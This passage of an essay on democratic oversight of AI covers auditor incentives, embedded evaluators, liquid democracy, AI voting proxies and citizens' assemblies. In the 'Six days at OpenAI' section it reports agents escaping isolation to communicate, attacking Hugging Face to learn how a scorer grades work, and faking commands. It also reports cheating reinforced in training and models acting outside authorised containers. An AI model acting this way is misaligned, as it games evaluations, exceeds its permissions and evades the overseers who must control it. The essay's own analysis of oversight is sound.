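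Companies get the same AI tools and can afford more of them, but how much that matters depends on the task. Suppose it costs $100,000 to have experts read a set of documents and $1,000 to have AI read them with one expert checking. A company with a $10 million lobbying budget could already afford the experts, so AI saves it some money, while a group with $50,000 can now get the documents read for the first time. The poorer side therefore gains more on tasks of fixed size, such as reading a proposed rule. But the side with more money keeps its advantage when there is no limit to the work it can create for the other, as with letters, amendments or legal demands. OpenAI's subpoenas already took small groups weeks to answer. Cheaper drafting would let any large company send more of them, although it would also help the groups reply.

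AI also cannot give the watchers access to unpublished information. Companies keep their test results, much of their code, and their conversations with officials private. A company can run the same tools on its own records as well as public ones, so disclosure law largely determines how much the watchers gain.

### Releases in weeks, remedies in years

California lawmakers introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its weaker successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. In those 20 months OpenAI alone released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, and the leading companies have released models more often since. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission's simplification package would delay them until as late as December 2027. Public deliberation is not much faster.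 Australia took about seven months from opening its consultation on AI to publishing an interim response.

Litigation can start quickly but usually takes a long time to finish. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to the company on 25 August, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm. California sued in November. noyb waited about four years and seven months for Ireland to fine Meta over its complaint about forced consent. If a company released a model every three months, a ruling that took that long would come 18 releases after the model it concerned.

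Companies can also keep building while a court decides whether they are allowed to. Civil rights and environmental groups sued Elon Musk's xAI over 27 gas turbines that powered a data centre near Memphis, arguing that the company lacked the necessary permits. Bode (2026) reported that by June 2026 there were 57 turbines, and the US Justice Department had asked the court to dismiss the case on grounds of national security. If the groups win, the turbines could still be shut down, but people nearby will already have breathed the pollution.

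The gap in speed matters less when a decision can be reversed. A court can order changes to a model on a company's own computers years after its release, though it cannot recall published weights. Laws and court orders can also cover a company's practices instead of a single model. A requirement to test every model before release still applies to the next model, and Bonta wants a judge to order this kind of change at OpenAI. Watchers can also be fast. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its bill.

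A more important difference is which side delay hurts. A developer generally needs permission before building a data centre, so neighbours can win by dragging out the process until it costs the developer too much money. Companies in the United States generally need no permission to release a model, so delay hurts whoever wants to stop them. A federal power to block unsafe models, like the one Senate negotiators were discussing in September, would shift some of the burden of delay to the companies. It would also delay useful products, and Stigler would expect the largest companies to try to turn any licence into a barrier against smaller ones. Still, a short period before release in which objections could affect the decision would probably help an engaged minority with little money more than a stronger right to sue afterwards.

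A waiting period helps only if somebody can find out what a model does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Outsiders learn about these models mostly from what companies and official testers disclose, and an employee cannot blow the whistle on behaviour that nobody at the company has seen. The new reporting laws have the same weakness. New York's deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer whose monitoring misses the incident never has to report it.

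## Delegating oversight to agencies, auditors and proxies

New York's reporting rule fails when a developer doesn't notice its own accident, so someone outside the company has to look for accidents it misses. Most voters will never do this themselves, but they can delegate it to an agent, such as a government agency, an outside auditor or a proxy who votes in their place. People already rely on agents to inspect aircraft and drinking water.

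### What the agent knows and who can sack it

Delegating oversight creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, here ultimately the public, gives a task to an agent who knows things the principal does not. An auditor knows whether it ran the tests or copied last year's results, and whether it hopes to win more work from the company it is auditing, but the principal sees only a report. The usual remedies are to choose agents carefully, check some of their work and dismiss those who do it badly.

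Dismissal protects the public only if someone acting for the public has the power to dismiss. Suppose an auditor has found a fault. If it reports the fault, the client will hire someone else and the auditor will lose F in future fees. If it hides the fault, a later check will expose the false report with probability p, and the auditor will then lose its licence, worth L. An auditor that cares only about money reports the fault when p × L is greater than F. If the client is worth $300 and the licence $3,000, checks must expose more than one false report in ten. A government can raise p by checking more often, or reduce F to zero by taking away the client's power to choose its auditor.

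### Agencies kept at arm's length

A principal usually wants an agent it can correct. In "Two Logics of Delegation" (2001), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that governments sometimes need an agent they cannot correct, because they cannot trust themselves to keep their promises. For example, a government that promises low inflation will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Businesses expect this and raise prices in advance, and workers demand higher wages, so inflation rises even if the government meant its promise. Handing interest rates to a central bank that ministers cannot overrule makes the promise believable.

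Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear loss of growth or employment. The economist Adam Posen objected that independence might not be the cause, because countries where banks and other financial firms strongly opposed inflation tended to get both low inflation and an independent central bank. If he is right, an independent agency still needs an organised outside group that wants it to succeed.

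A minister deciding whether a national AI champion may release a risky model just before an election faces a similar temptation, so there is a case for insulating whoever decides from electoral pressure. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out when a democracy should do this. Legislators should be able to state the agency's goal clearly enough to check. The public's wishes about that goal should be fairly settled, and it should be one that politicians have trouble sticking to. The agency's tools should be known to work, and outside experts should be able to judge its performance. The agency should not make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses, and the legislature must be able to oversee it.

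Inflation suits these conditions well because statisticians publish a number for it every month, but there is no such number for "safe AI". Large majorities want AI rules, but polls give little evidence of how much they would give up for them. Deciding whether to delay a model that would speed up drug research and eliminate 100,000 jobs also means choosing who wins and who loses. Under Tucker's conditions, an insulated agency could measure what AI models can do and publish the results, but elected legislators should decide how much danger is acceptable.

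The three best-known public bodies in this field mostly do the measuring, but none has a central bank's insulation.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Test advanced models and research their risks | Test models and develop voluntary standards, with a focus on national security | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
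| Powers | Relies on companies' cooperation | Relies on agreements with companies | Can demand information, evaluate models and prepare fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Funding | The science department's budget, after an initial £100 million | The Commerce Department's budget; Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 | The European Commission's budget |
| Who directs it | Ministers | The commerce secretary | The Commission |

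Ministers set up the British institute without an act of Parliament, and they could change it the same way. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported that the two companies had agreed in 2024 to give the American body, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to new models before and after release. The Commerce Department also removed "Safety" from that institute's name in June 2025.

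Outside experts also need to see what the government is doing. The federal government was not letting them, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who have the training to recognise risks from AI, can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a risk across the Union. But the Commission decides how to respond to an alert, and it was also trying to simplify the AI Act.

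If an institute is weakly insulated from ministers, voters who dislike what ministers do with it can vote them out, but this advantage is small when few of those voters know the institute exists. The British institute has still been useful without powers of compulsion. In December 2026 it published a warning that models were becoming harder to monitor, even though its work depends on the companies that make them.

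### Factories that could not choose their auditors

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the board, on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

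Half the plants, picked at random, went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the experiment changed four things:

- It assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- It paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- It sent independent technicians, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, it tied auditors' pay to how accurate those repeat visits showed them to be.

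Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look believable. In the reformed group, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups at once were more truthful about the plants that had not chosen them, which is hard to explain by differences in honesty between auditors.

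Factories in the reformed group cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Gujarat's auditors already had to follow many rules before the experiment. The board recertified them every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. A firm could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet auditors and plants both said that a plant could buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to take the readings. In the formula, L was large but p was close to zero, because the board thought the reports were worthless and barely reviewed them.

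The four changes were introduced together, so Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each one contributed, though they found some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. It is also much easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions, which any technician with the right equipment can do, than to remeasure whether an AI model would deceive its developer.

Even this success took time to become policy. The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but did not put them into practice until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines required random assignment.

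### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

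The investigators established that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been aimed more at learning how an automated scorer would grade their work than at stealing answers. At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked, and as far as the investigators could see, these were all small tests.

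The investigators also checked whether their transcripts were complete. OpenAI had first given them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much larger set. They then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to a transcript, and concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the message board's activity. Few watchdogs can run such a check, and these investigators could only because OpenAI cooperated.

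The investigation had other limits. It covered seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, but not whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI to analyse it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

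The question about training may matter most for preventing another attack. According to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), OpenAI reported that complex cheating rose during a training run and that training then reinforced it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. But the public has no independent account of how the behaviour arose.

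OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR reported that, apart from cases it noted, the redactions removed nothing important. In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. METR had refused OpenAI's money, but F was still above zero because a company can also withhold future access. American air accident investigators don't have this problem because they can demand records and don't need an airline's invitation.

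An elected legislator may now see less of an AI company than METR, a non-profit that voters cannot dismiss. Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, asked Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. On 2 September he complained that the company had not released the logs he asked for or fully answered most of his questions, including how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container (Casar, 2026).

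### Access by invitation

Ten days after that letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company permanently. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

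Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR evaluators had moved in at Anthropic and that the company could not veto their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

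The first results, which came on 5 November, show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. METR was evidently willing to question its host's judgment in public. On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

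That is a reasonable compromise between secrecy and disclosure, since publishing the evidence might speed up the research METR was worried about. But readers who cannot check the evidence must trust METR instead of Anthropic, though METR is probably the better agent.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI offered outside evaluators less than Altman had promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It can publish unfavourable findings, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not to remove a conclusion merely because it is embarrassing. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,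 Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes all this but objects that it isn't employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

METR's part of the agreement fills some of the gap left in August. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.

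These arrangements still lack most of what made the Gujarat auditors honest. The companies picked their evaluators, no second team makes unannounced repeats of a sample of the tests, and no evaluator's income depends on its accuracy. METR's refusal of payment is a good substitute for a central pool, but it will not work for a whole industry. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund it and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

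*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, also objects that evaluators cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government, if the company they judge hired them and chose the thresholds. It proposes a citizens' assembly as a witness that all sides could believe.

### Licensing the verifiers

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) begin by noting that the public learned about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification of AI, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. In "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" (2019), Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of accidents. Each AI company would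 have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the target. A regulator whose clients missed the target would lose its licence. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed a version of this that would have given developers certified by a private regulator some protection from lawsuits.

Private regulators could bring in expertise that governments can't afford to hire, and they could rewrite their tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But Gujarat licensed its auditors, threatened to revoke their licences and let plants choose which auditor to use, and the result was 29% false passes. Competition for clients rewards leniency unless the government checks often enough to catch it. Hadfield and Clark expect governments to check outcomes, which works well for frequent harms such as wrongly refused loans. But for a catastrophe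 that might happen once, revoking a licence afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo independent audits every year from January 2028 and publish summaries. According to MINT Research, developers commission these audits themselves, so the law resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would not even have required evaluators to be licensed.

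Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. AVERI accepts no cash from the leading AI companies or their executives, though it does accept free use of their models. A company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them, and an evaluator who obtains the model could leak it. To prevent both, AVERI tested one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the summer of 2026 inside a locked computing environment that kept the questions from Google and the model from AVERI. The method worked but had limits. For example, it relied on Google's own services to verify the environment, and AVERI could not inspect all of the code. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score, so the public did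 not learn how the model did.

Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors. Gujarat had plenty of audit firms, but only a few organisations have skills comparable to those of METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Until there are more, a regulator could at least choose which auditor examines each company and have a second auditor repeat part of the work.

### Lending a vote to someone better informed

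Agencies and auditors act for everyone at once, whereas liquid democracy lets each person pick their own agent. People can vote directly on a question or give their vote to someone else, who can use it or pass it on. The original voter can take it back at any time. A retired nurse who follows hospital funding might keep her vote on hospitals and give her vote on AI to her niece, an engineer. If the niece passes both their votes to a colleague who tests AI systems, the colleague casts three votes, including their own.

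Suppose the question has a right answer, such as whether a certain model could help someone build a weapon. The colleague is right 80% of the time, and the nurse and niece are each right 60% of the time, independently. A majority vote of the three is right about 74% of the time, so delegating to the colleague helps. But if there are 100 people like the nurse and niece instead of two, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time, because their independent errors mostly cancel out. If all 100 give their votes to the colleague, the group is right only 80% of the time.

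Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia proved a general version of this in "Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective" (2018). In their model, voters in a social network know which of their neighbours are better informed than they are, and delegate using only that local knowledge. No local rule for delegating can do clearly better than direct voting in at least some networks while never doing noticeably worse in a large group. One popular, well-connected person can attract so many votes that the group's decision depends on whether that person is right. A rule that caps how many votes anyone can hold meets both conditions, but somebody must then see the whole network and enforce the cap.

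Procaccia later co-wrote "In Defense of Liquid Democracy" (2021) with Daniel Halpern and others. The impossibility proof covers every possible network, including very lopsided ones. But votes are unlikely to pile up on a few people if voters choose their delegates partly by chance and better-informed people attract more votes, though not overwhelmingly more. Under these conditions, liquid democracy does no harm in large groups and often helps. The dispute is therefore largely about how people actually choose their delegates.

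Experiments give the critics some support. In "Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting" (2022), Joseph Campbell, Alessandra Casella and colleagues let participants delegate their votes to people who were better informed. One experiment was a tightly controlled laboratory study, and the other was an online task in which participants judged ambiguous images. In both, people delegated far more than they should have, and the groups did worse than when everybody voted and worse than when members could abstain but not delegate. Someone who knows little about AI policy might therefore help more by abstaining than by giving a vote to an expert, which weakens the case for using delegation to make up for disengagement.

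#### Pirates and token holders

Germany's Pirate Party used liquid democracy from 2010 to develop its policies online. Christoph Kling and colleagues studied more than three years of its records in "Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy" (2015). A few "super-voters" collected very large numbers of delegated votes. One of them, the linguistics professor Martin Haase, held well over a hundred. Super-voters sometimes had enough votes to decide a result by themselves, but they usually sided with the majority and seldom changed the outcome. This is reassuring about the Pirates, but it is weaker evidence about organisations where a super-voter could get rich by opposing the majority.

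Some cryptocurrency projects give users tokens that carry votes, which they can lend to delegates. In "What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?" (2024), Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki examined 18 such organisations, with about 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Although holders had money at stake and could delegate in a few clicks, they delegated a minority of their tokens, and a small number of delegates held much of the voting power.

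In 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large investor known as Humpy, proposed that Compound, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, put 499,000 of its tokens, then worth about $24 million, into an investment vault the group had designed. Earlier versions of the proposal had failed, but this one passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Compound has ten million tokens, so the winners had less than 7% of the possible votes, and about 87% of the tokens weren't used to vote.

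Regular participants called it an attack, though the group had followed the rules. Within days Humpy agreed to cancel the plan in return for work on a way to share Compound's income with token holders. Only a few professional delegates and a security adviser had noticed in time, and they lost the vote. The tokens stayed in Compound's treasury only because Humpy was willing to bargain.

### Software that votes for people

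If people won't vote and human delegates gather too much power, perhaps each person could have a software delegate. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would learn the citizen's views and vote on every bill. In 2025 the foundation behind NEAR, another cryptocurrency network, said it was working on AI delegates to deal with low turnout. Such a delegate could read every proposal at almost no cost, so Downs's C would hardly matter, and it would have been available to vote on the Sunday of the Compound vote.

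An AI proxy's value depends on how well it predicts what its owner wants. Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo tested this with language models, using Brazilians' opinions of policies from the 2022 presidential election. In the first version of their 2024 paper, "Large Language Models as Agents for Augmented Democracy", the models predicted an individual's choices correctly 69% to 76% of the time. The models were more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants than for others.

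Joon Sung Park and colleagues got closer in "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People" (2024) by first interviewing each participant for two hours. Their software matched people's answers to a standard survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For someone who repeated 80% of their own answers, the software would match about 68%. Current models would probably do better than the 2023 and 2024 models behind these results, but few people who ignore AI policy will sit through a two-hour interview about their opinions.

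Delegates' errors matter much less if they are equally common on both sides of a vote. Suppose 55% of voters want a rule and each person's delegate votes as that person wants 75% of the time. The rule then gets 52.5% of the votes and still passes. But suppose the delegates are right for 70% of those who want the rule and 80% of those who don't. The rule then gets only 47.5% and fails, although the delegates are right about as often overall. Nothing in the count would look odd, and people who had stopped following the subject would have no reason to check.

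Converse's work suggests that many people have no settled view of AI policy for the software to predict. If a software delegate votes for them anyway, its vote will tend to reflect how a developer trained the model. Because a few companies make most of the leading models, one software update could change millions of votes on the same day. On a bill to regulate AI companies, those companies' own products might cast these votes.

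A safer delegate would abstain when it is unsure, or send its owner a short message when a vote is close and the owner's interests are at stake. Used this way, the software is more like Zaller's burglar alarm than a representative, and people would still have to answer the message.

### Capture and recall when nobody is watching

All these agents can go wrong without the public noticing, but they differ in who can put it right.

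| Agent | Who can dismiss or redirect it | Easiest way to capture it | If the public ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Ministers or legislators | Change its task, or hire away its staff | Continues until someone in government takes an interest |
| Auditor invited by a company | In practice, the company | Threaten to withhold access or fees | Has little protection if the company drops it |
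| Human proxy | Each voter, at any time | Gather votes or buy them | Keeps the votes of people who have forgotten lending them |
| AI proxy | Each voter, while the supplier can alter it | Change the model | Repeats the same bias in every vote |

When the public is disengaged, proxies are probably the hardest overseers to recall in practice, although they look like the most democratic choice because each person can take back their own vote at once and for any reason. A million people have to notice the problem separately, and each gains almost nothing by acting. An agency is formally harder to dismiss, but a few legislators can do it for everybody. This helps an engaged minority, which needs to persuade only those legislators, but it helps a company's lobbyists for the same reason.

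Making delegated votes expire after a year would stop proxies from keeping votes that people have forgotten they delegated. But it would turn many of those votes into abstentions, and abstentions made the Compound vote so cheap to win. A cap on how many votes one person can hold has fewer drawbacks, as long as the organisation can stop people from opening several accounts.

The most useful finding of the Gujarat experiment is that auditors can be made much more reliable without public attention. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators were wise to prefer fire alarms, which rely on complaints, to patrols, because complaints reach legislators without effort on their part. But the neighbours of a Gujarati factory could not complain about a false reading they had never seen. Random rechecks are a form of patrol, and they improved the auditors' reports without a public campaign or scandal.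 They worked because every auditor knew that a technician might repeat one reading in five.

For AI, that suggests an agency that chooses the evaluators, pays them from a levy on developers and sends a second team to repeat some of their tests, while legislators decide what counts as too dangerous. Evaluators would need a legal right of access, or companies could still punish them by denying them access. The agency itself is a weak point, because a hostile minister could cut its funding or redirect its work. Setting the levy and the share of tests to be repeated in law would make that harder, since the minister would then need a vote in the legislature, where someone might object.

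## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

Even if an agency chooses AI evaluators well and checks their work, somebody still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Legislators can do it, but they know little about what their voters would accept, because many voters have never thought about it. A citizens' assembly is one way to find out without needing most people to follow the subject. Organisers pick people by lot and pay them to spend several days hearing evidence, discussing it and making recommendations.

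### Thirty thousand letters

Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* describes the whole procedure for one such assembly. In 2019 six committees of the House of Commons commissioned it to advise on how Britain should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. That November, Parliament began sending invitations to 30,000 addresses. It drew 80% of them at random from the whole country and 20% from the most deprived areas, where fewer people usually reply.

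Of those invited, 1,748 (5.8%) said they were willing and free on the right dates. They answered questions about their age, gender, ethnicity, education, home and concern about climate change. A computer then drew 110 of them at random so that the group matched the population on all these traits, and 108 turned up. Members received £150 per weekend, plus travel, hotel and childcare costs.

The members met over six weekends between January and May 2020, the last three online because of the pandemic. Forty-seven speakers gave evidence. Some had to cover the range of views on a topic, others argued for their own, and members knew which was which. Members discussed the evidence at small tables, each with a professional facilitator, and then voted on options that they had written themselves or that had been prepared in advance.

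The last step, an official reply, was weak in this case. The committees had promised only to use the results when scrutinising the government, so no minister had to accept a recommendation or explain a refusal.

### Who says yes

About 94% of the invitations produced no volunteer. People who are interested in politics, trust officials or have free weekends are more likely to accept, so an assembly meant to make up for disengagement loses many disengaged people at the invitation stage.

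The computer's draw corrects this only for traits the organisers measure. Suppose half the population trusts politicians, and 8% of that half accept an invitation but only 4% of the other half do. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then trust politicians. Matching them to the population by age and education will barely change that, unless trust varies with age or education. The British organisers guarded against the most obvious bias by setting a quota for concern about climate change, and 49% of members were very concerned, compared with 52% of the public. An assembly on AI could set a similar quota, since pollsters regularly ask people how worried they are about AI.

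Quotas can be unfair to individual volunteers. If three graduates and one non-graduate volunteer for two places, and the quota is one of each, the non-graduate is certain to serve while each graduate has a one-in-three chance. Some inequality is unavoidable, but *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) found that a widely used selection method made it much worse than necessary. The method added members one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later, and some volunteers with unusual combinations of traits had almost no chance of being chosen.

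Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, works on whole panels instead. It builds a set of panels that meet the quotas, then gives each panel a probability so that the least likely volunteer has the highest possible chance of selection. It does the same for the next least likely volunteer, and so on, then draws one panel. Flanigan and colleagues tested it on data from ten real assemblies. The one with the most volunteers had 1,727 for 110 places, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The old method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, and LEXIMIN raised the minimum to 2.6%.

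LEXIMIN makes the draw fairer to people who volunteered, but it doesn't correct for those who ignored the invitation. Even so, the resulting assembly resembles the public far more than the respondents to an ordinary consultation do. Of the 108 members of the British assembly, 39 had few or no qualifications, whereas the NTIA's consultation on AI mostly attracted insiders.

### How far 150 people can stand in for millions

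Suppose everyone accepted, so that 150 members were a truly random sample of the population. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have three members on average. The probability that it would have none is

(1 − 0.02)^150 ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. Quotas prevent this for the groups that organisers think of. In a plain draw of 108 UK residents, there would also be about a 5% chance of having nobody from Northern Ireland. The climate assembly's quotas ruled that out, and its organisers also included slightly more people from there than its population required, because one member's illness could leave such a small group poorly represented for a weekend.

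Close votes are less reliable. If 55% of the public favour a measure, an average of 82.5 members out of 150 will favour it, with a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 6.1. By chance, a majority of members would oppose the measure about 9.5% of the time, and the assembly would split evenly another 3% of the time. With 600 members, a majority would oppose it less than 1% of the time. Requiring 60% opposition to reject a measure would cost less than adding members, and 150 random people would almost never reach that threshold when 55% of the public favour the measure.

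These calculations assume that members report the opinions they arrived with. But discussion is meant to change opinions, and all the members hear the same speakers. If one persuasive expert sways all of them, adding members doesn't help, much as adding voters doesn't fix Penrose's calculation when voters swing together. Two assemblies working separately on the same question, with different speakers, would show how much the answer depends on the experts, but few commissioners want to pay for both.

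### What randomly chosen people have recommended on AI

During Belgium's presidency of the EU's Council in the first half of 2024, its government asked 60 residents, chosen by lot, how the EU should deal with AI. They met for three weekends between February and April and agreed on nine messages, emphasising human control of AI systems and better public education about them. The organisers hoped to influence the EU's priorities for the next five years. But negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, and it is hard to trace any later rule to the panel.

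Taiwan's digital ministry asked a much narrower question in March 2024, which was how to stop fraudulent advertisements without censoring speech. Fraudsters were using AI to make famous people, such as NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, appear to recommend investments. According to Tang, the minister at the time, the ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers from 111, a number people know belongs to the government. Thousands volunteered, and the ministry chose 447 to match the population. They met online in about 45 groups of ten.

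According to Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, 85% of the members agreed that platforms should label advertisements as probable scams unless somebody had signed for them, that platforms should be liable for losses from fake advertisements, and that the government should slow traffic to services that refused to comply. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made large platforms verify advertisers and could make them share liability for victims' losses.

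This is the best result any assembly on AI has had, though the main source for this is the politician who commissioned the assembly. In a transcript on archive.tw (2024), a ministry official described the members as statistically representative of all Taiwan, but they were volunteers too, probably from only a few per cent of the people who received the message. The ministry already wanted a law. The deliberation probably helped most by showing legislators that strict liability for platforms was popular and that ordinary people did not see it as censorship.

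#### Forums run by companies

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants in this project, Collective Constitutional AI, came from a survey panel chosen to resemble the adult population. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them, but they never discussed them, so the project was not really an assembly. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own version.

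The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic adopted one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, for its Claude 3 models in 2024. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who has advised OpenAI on a similar programme, complains about this in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

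Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run larger forums for Meta. One in 2022, on bullying in virtual reality, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Two more, in 2023 and 2024, each had over 1,000 people and discussed questions such as whether chatbots should remember what users tell them. The Lab then began a forum for several companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and PayPal. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, according to the Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks but would accept them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

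These findings are sensible, and a product designer could use them right away, but none of the companies promised to. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the areas the company was already focusing on, which doesn't commit it to any change.

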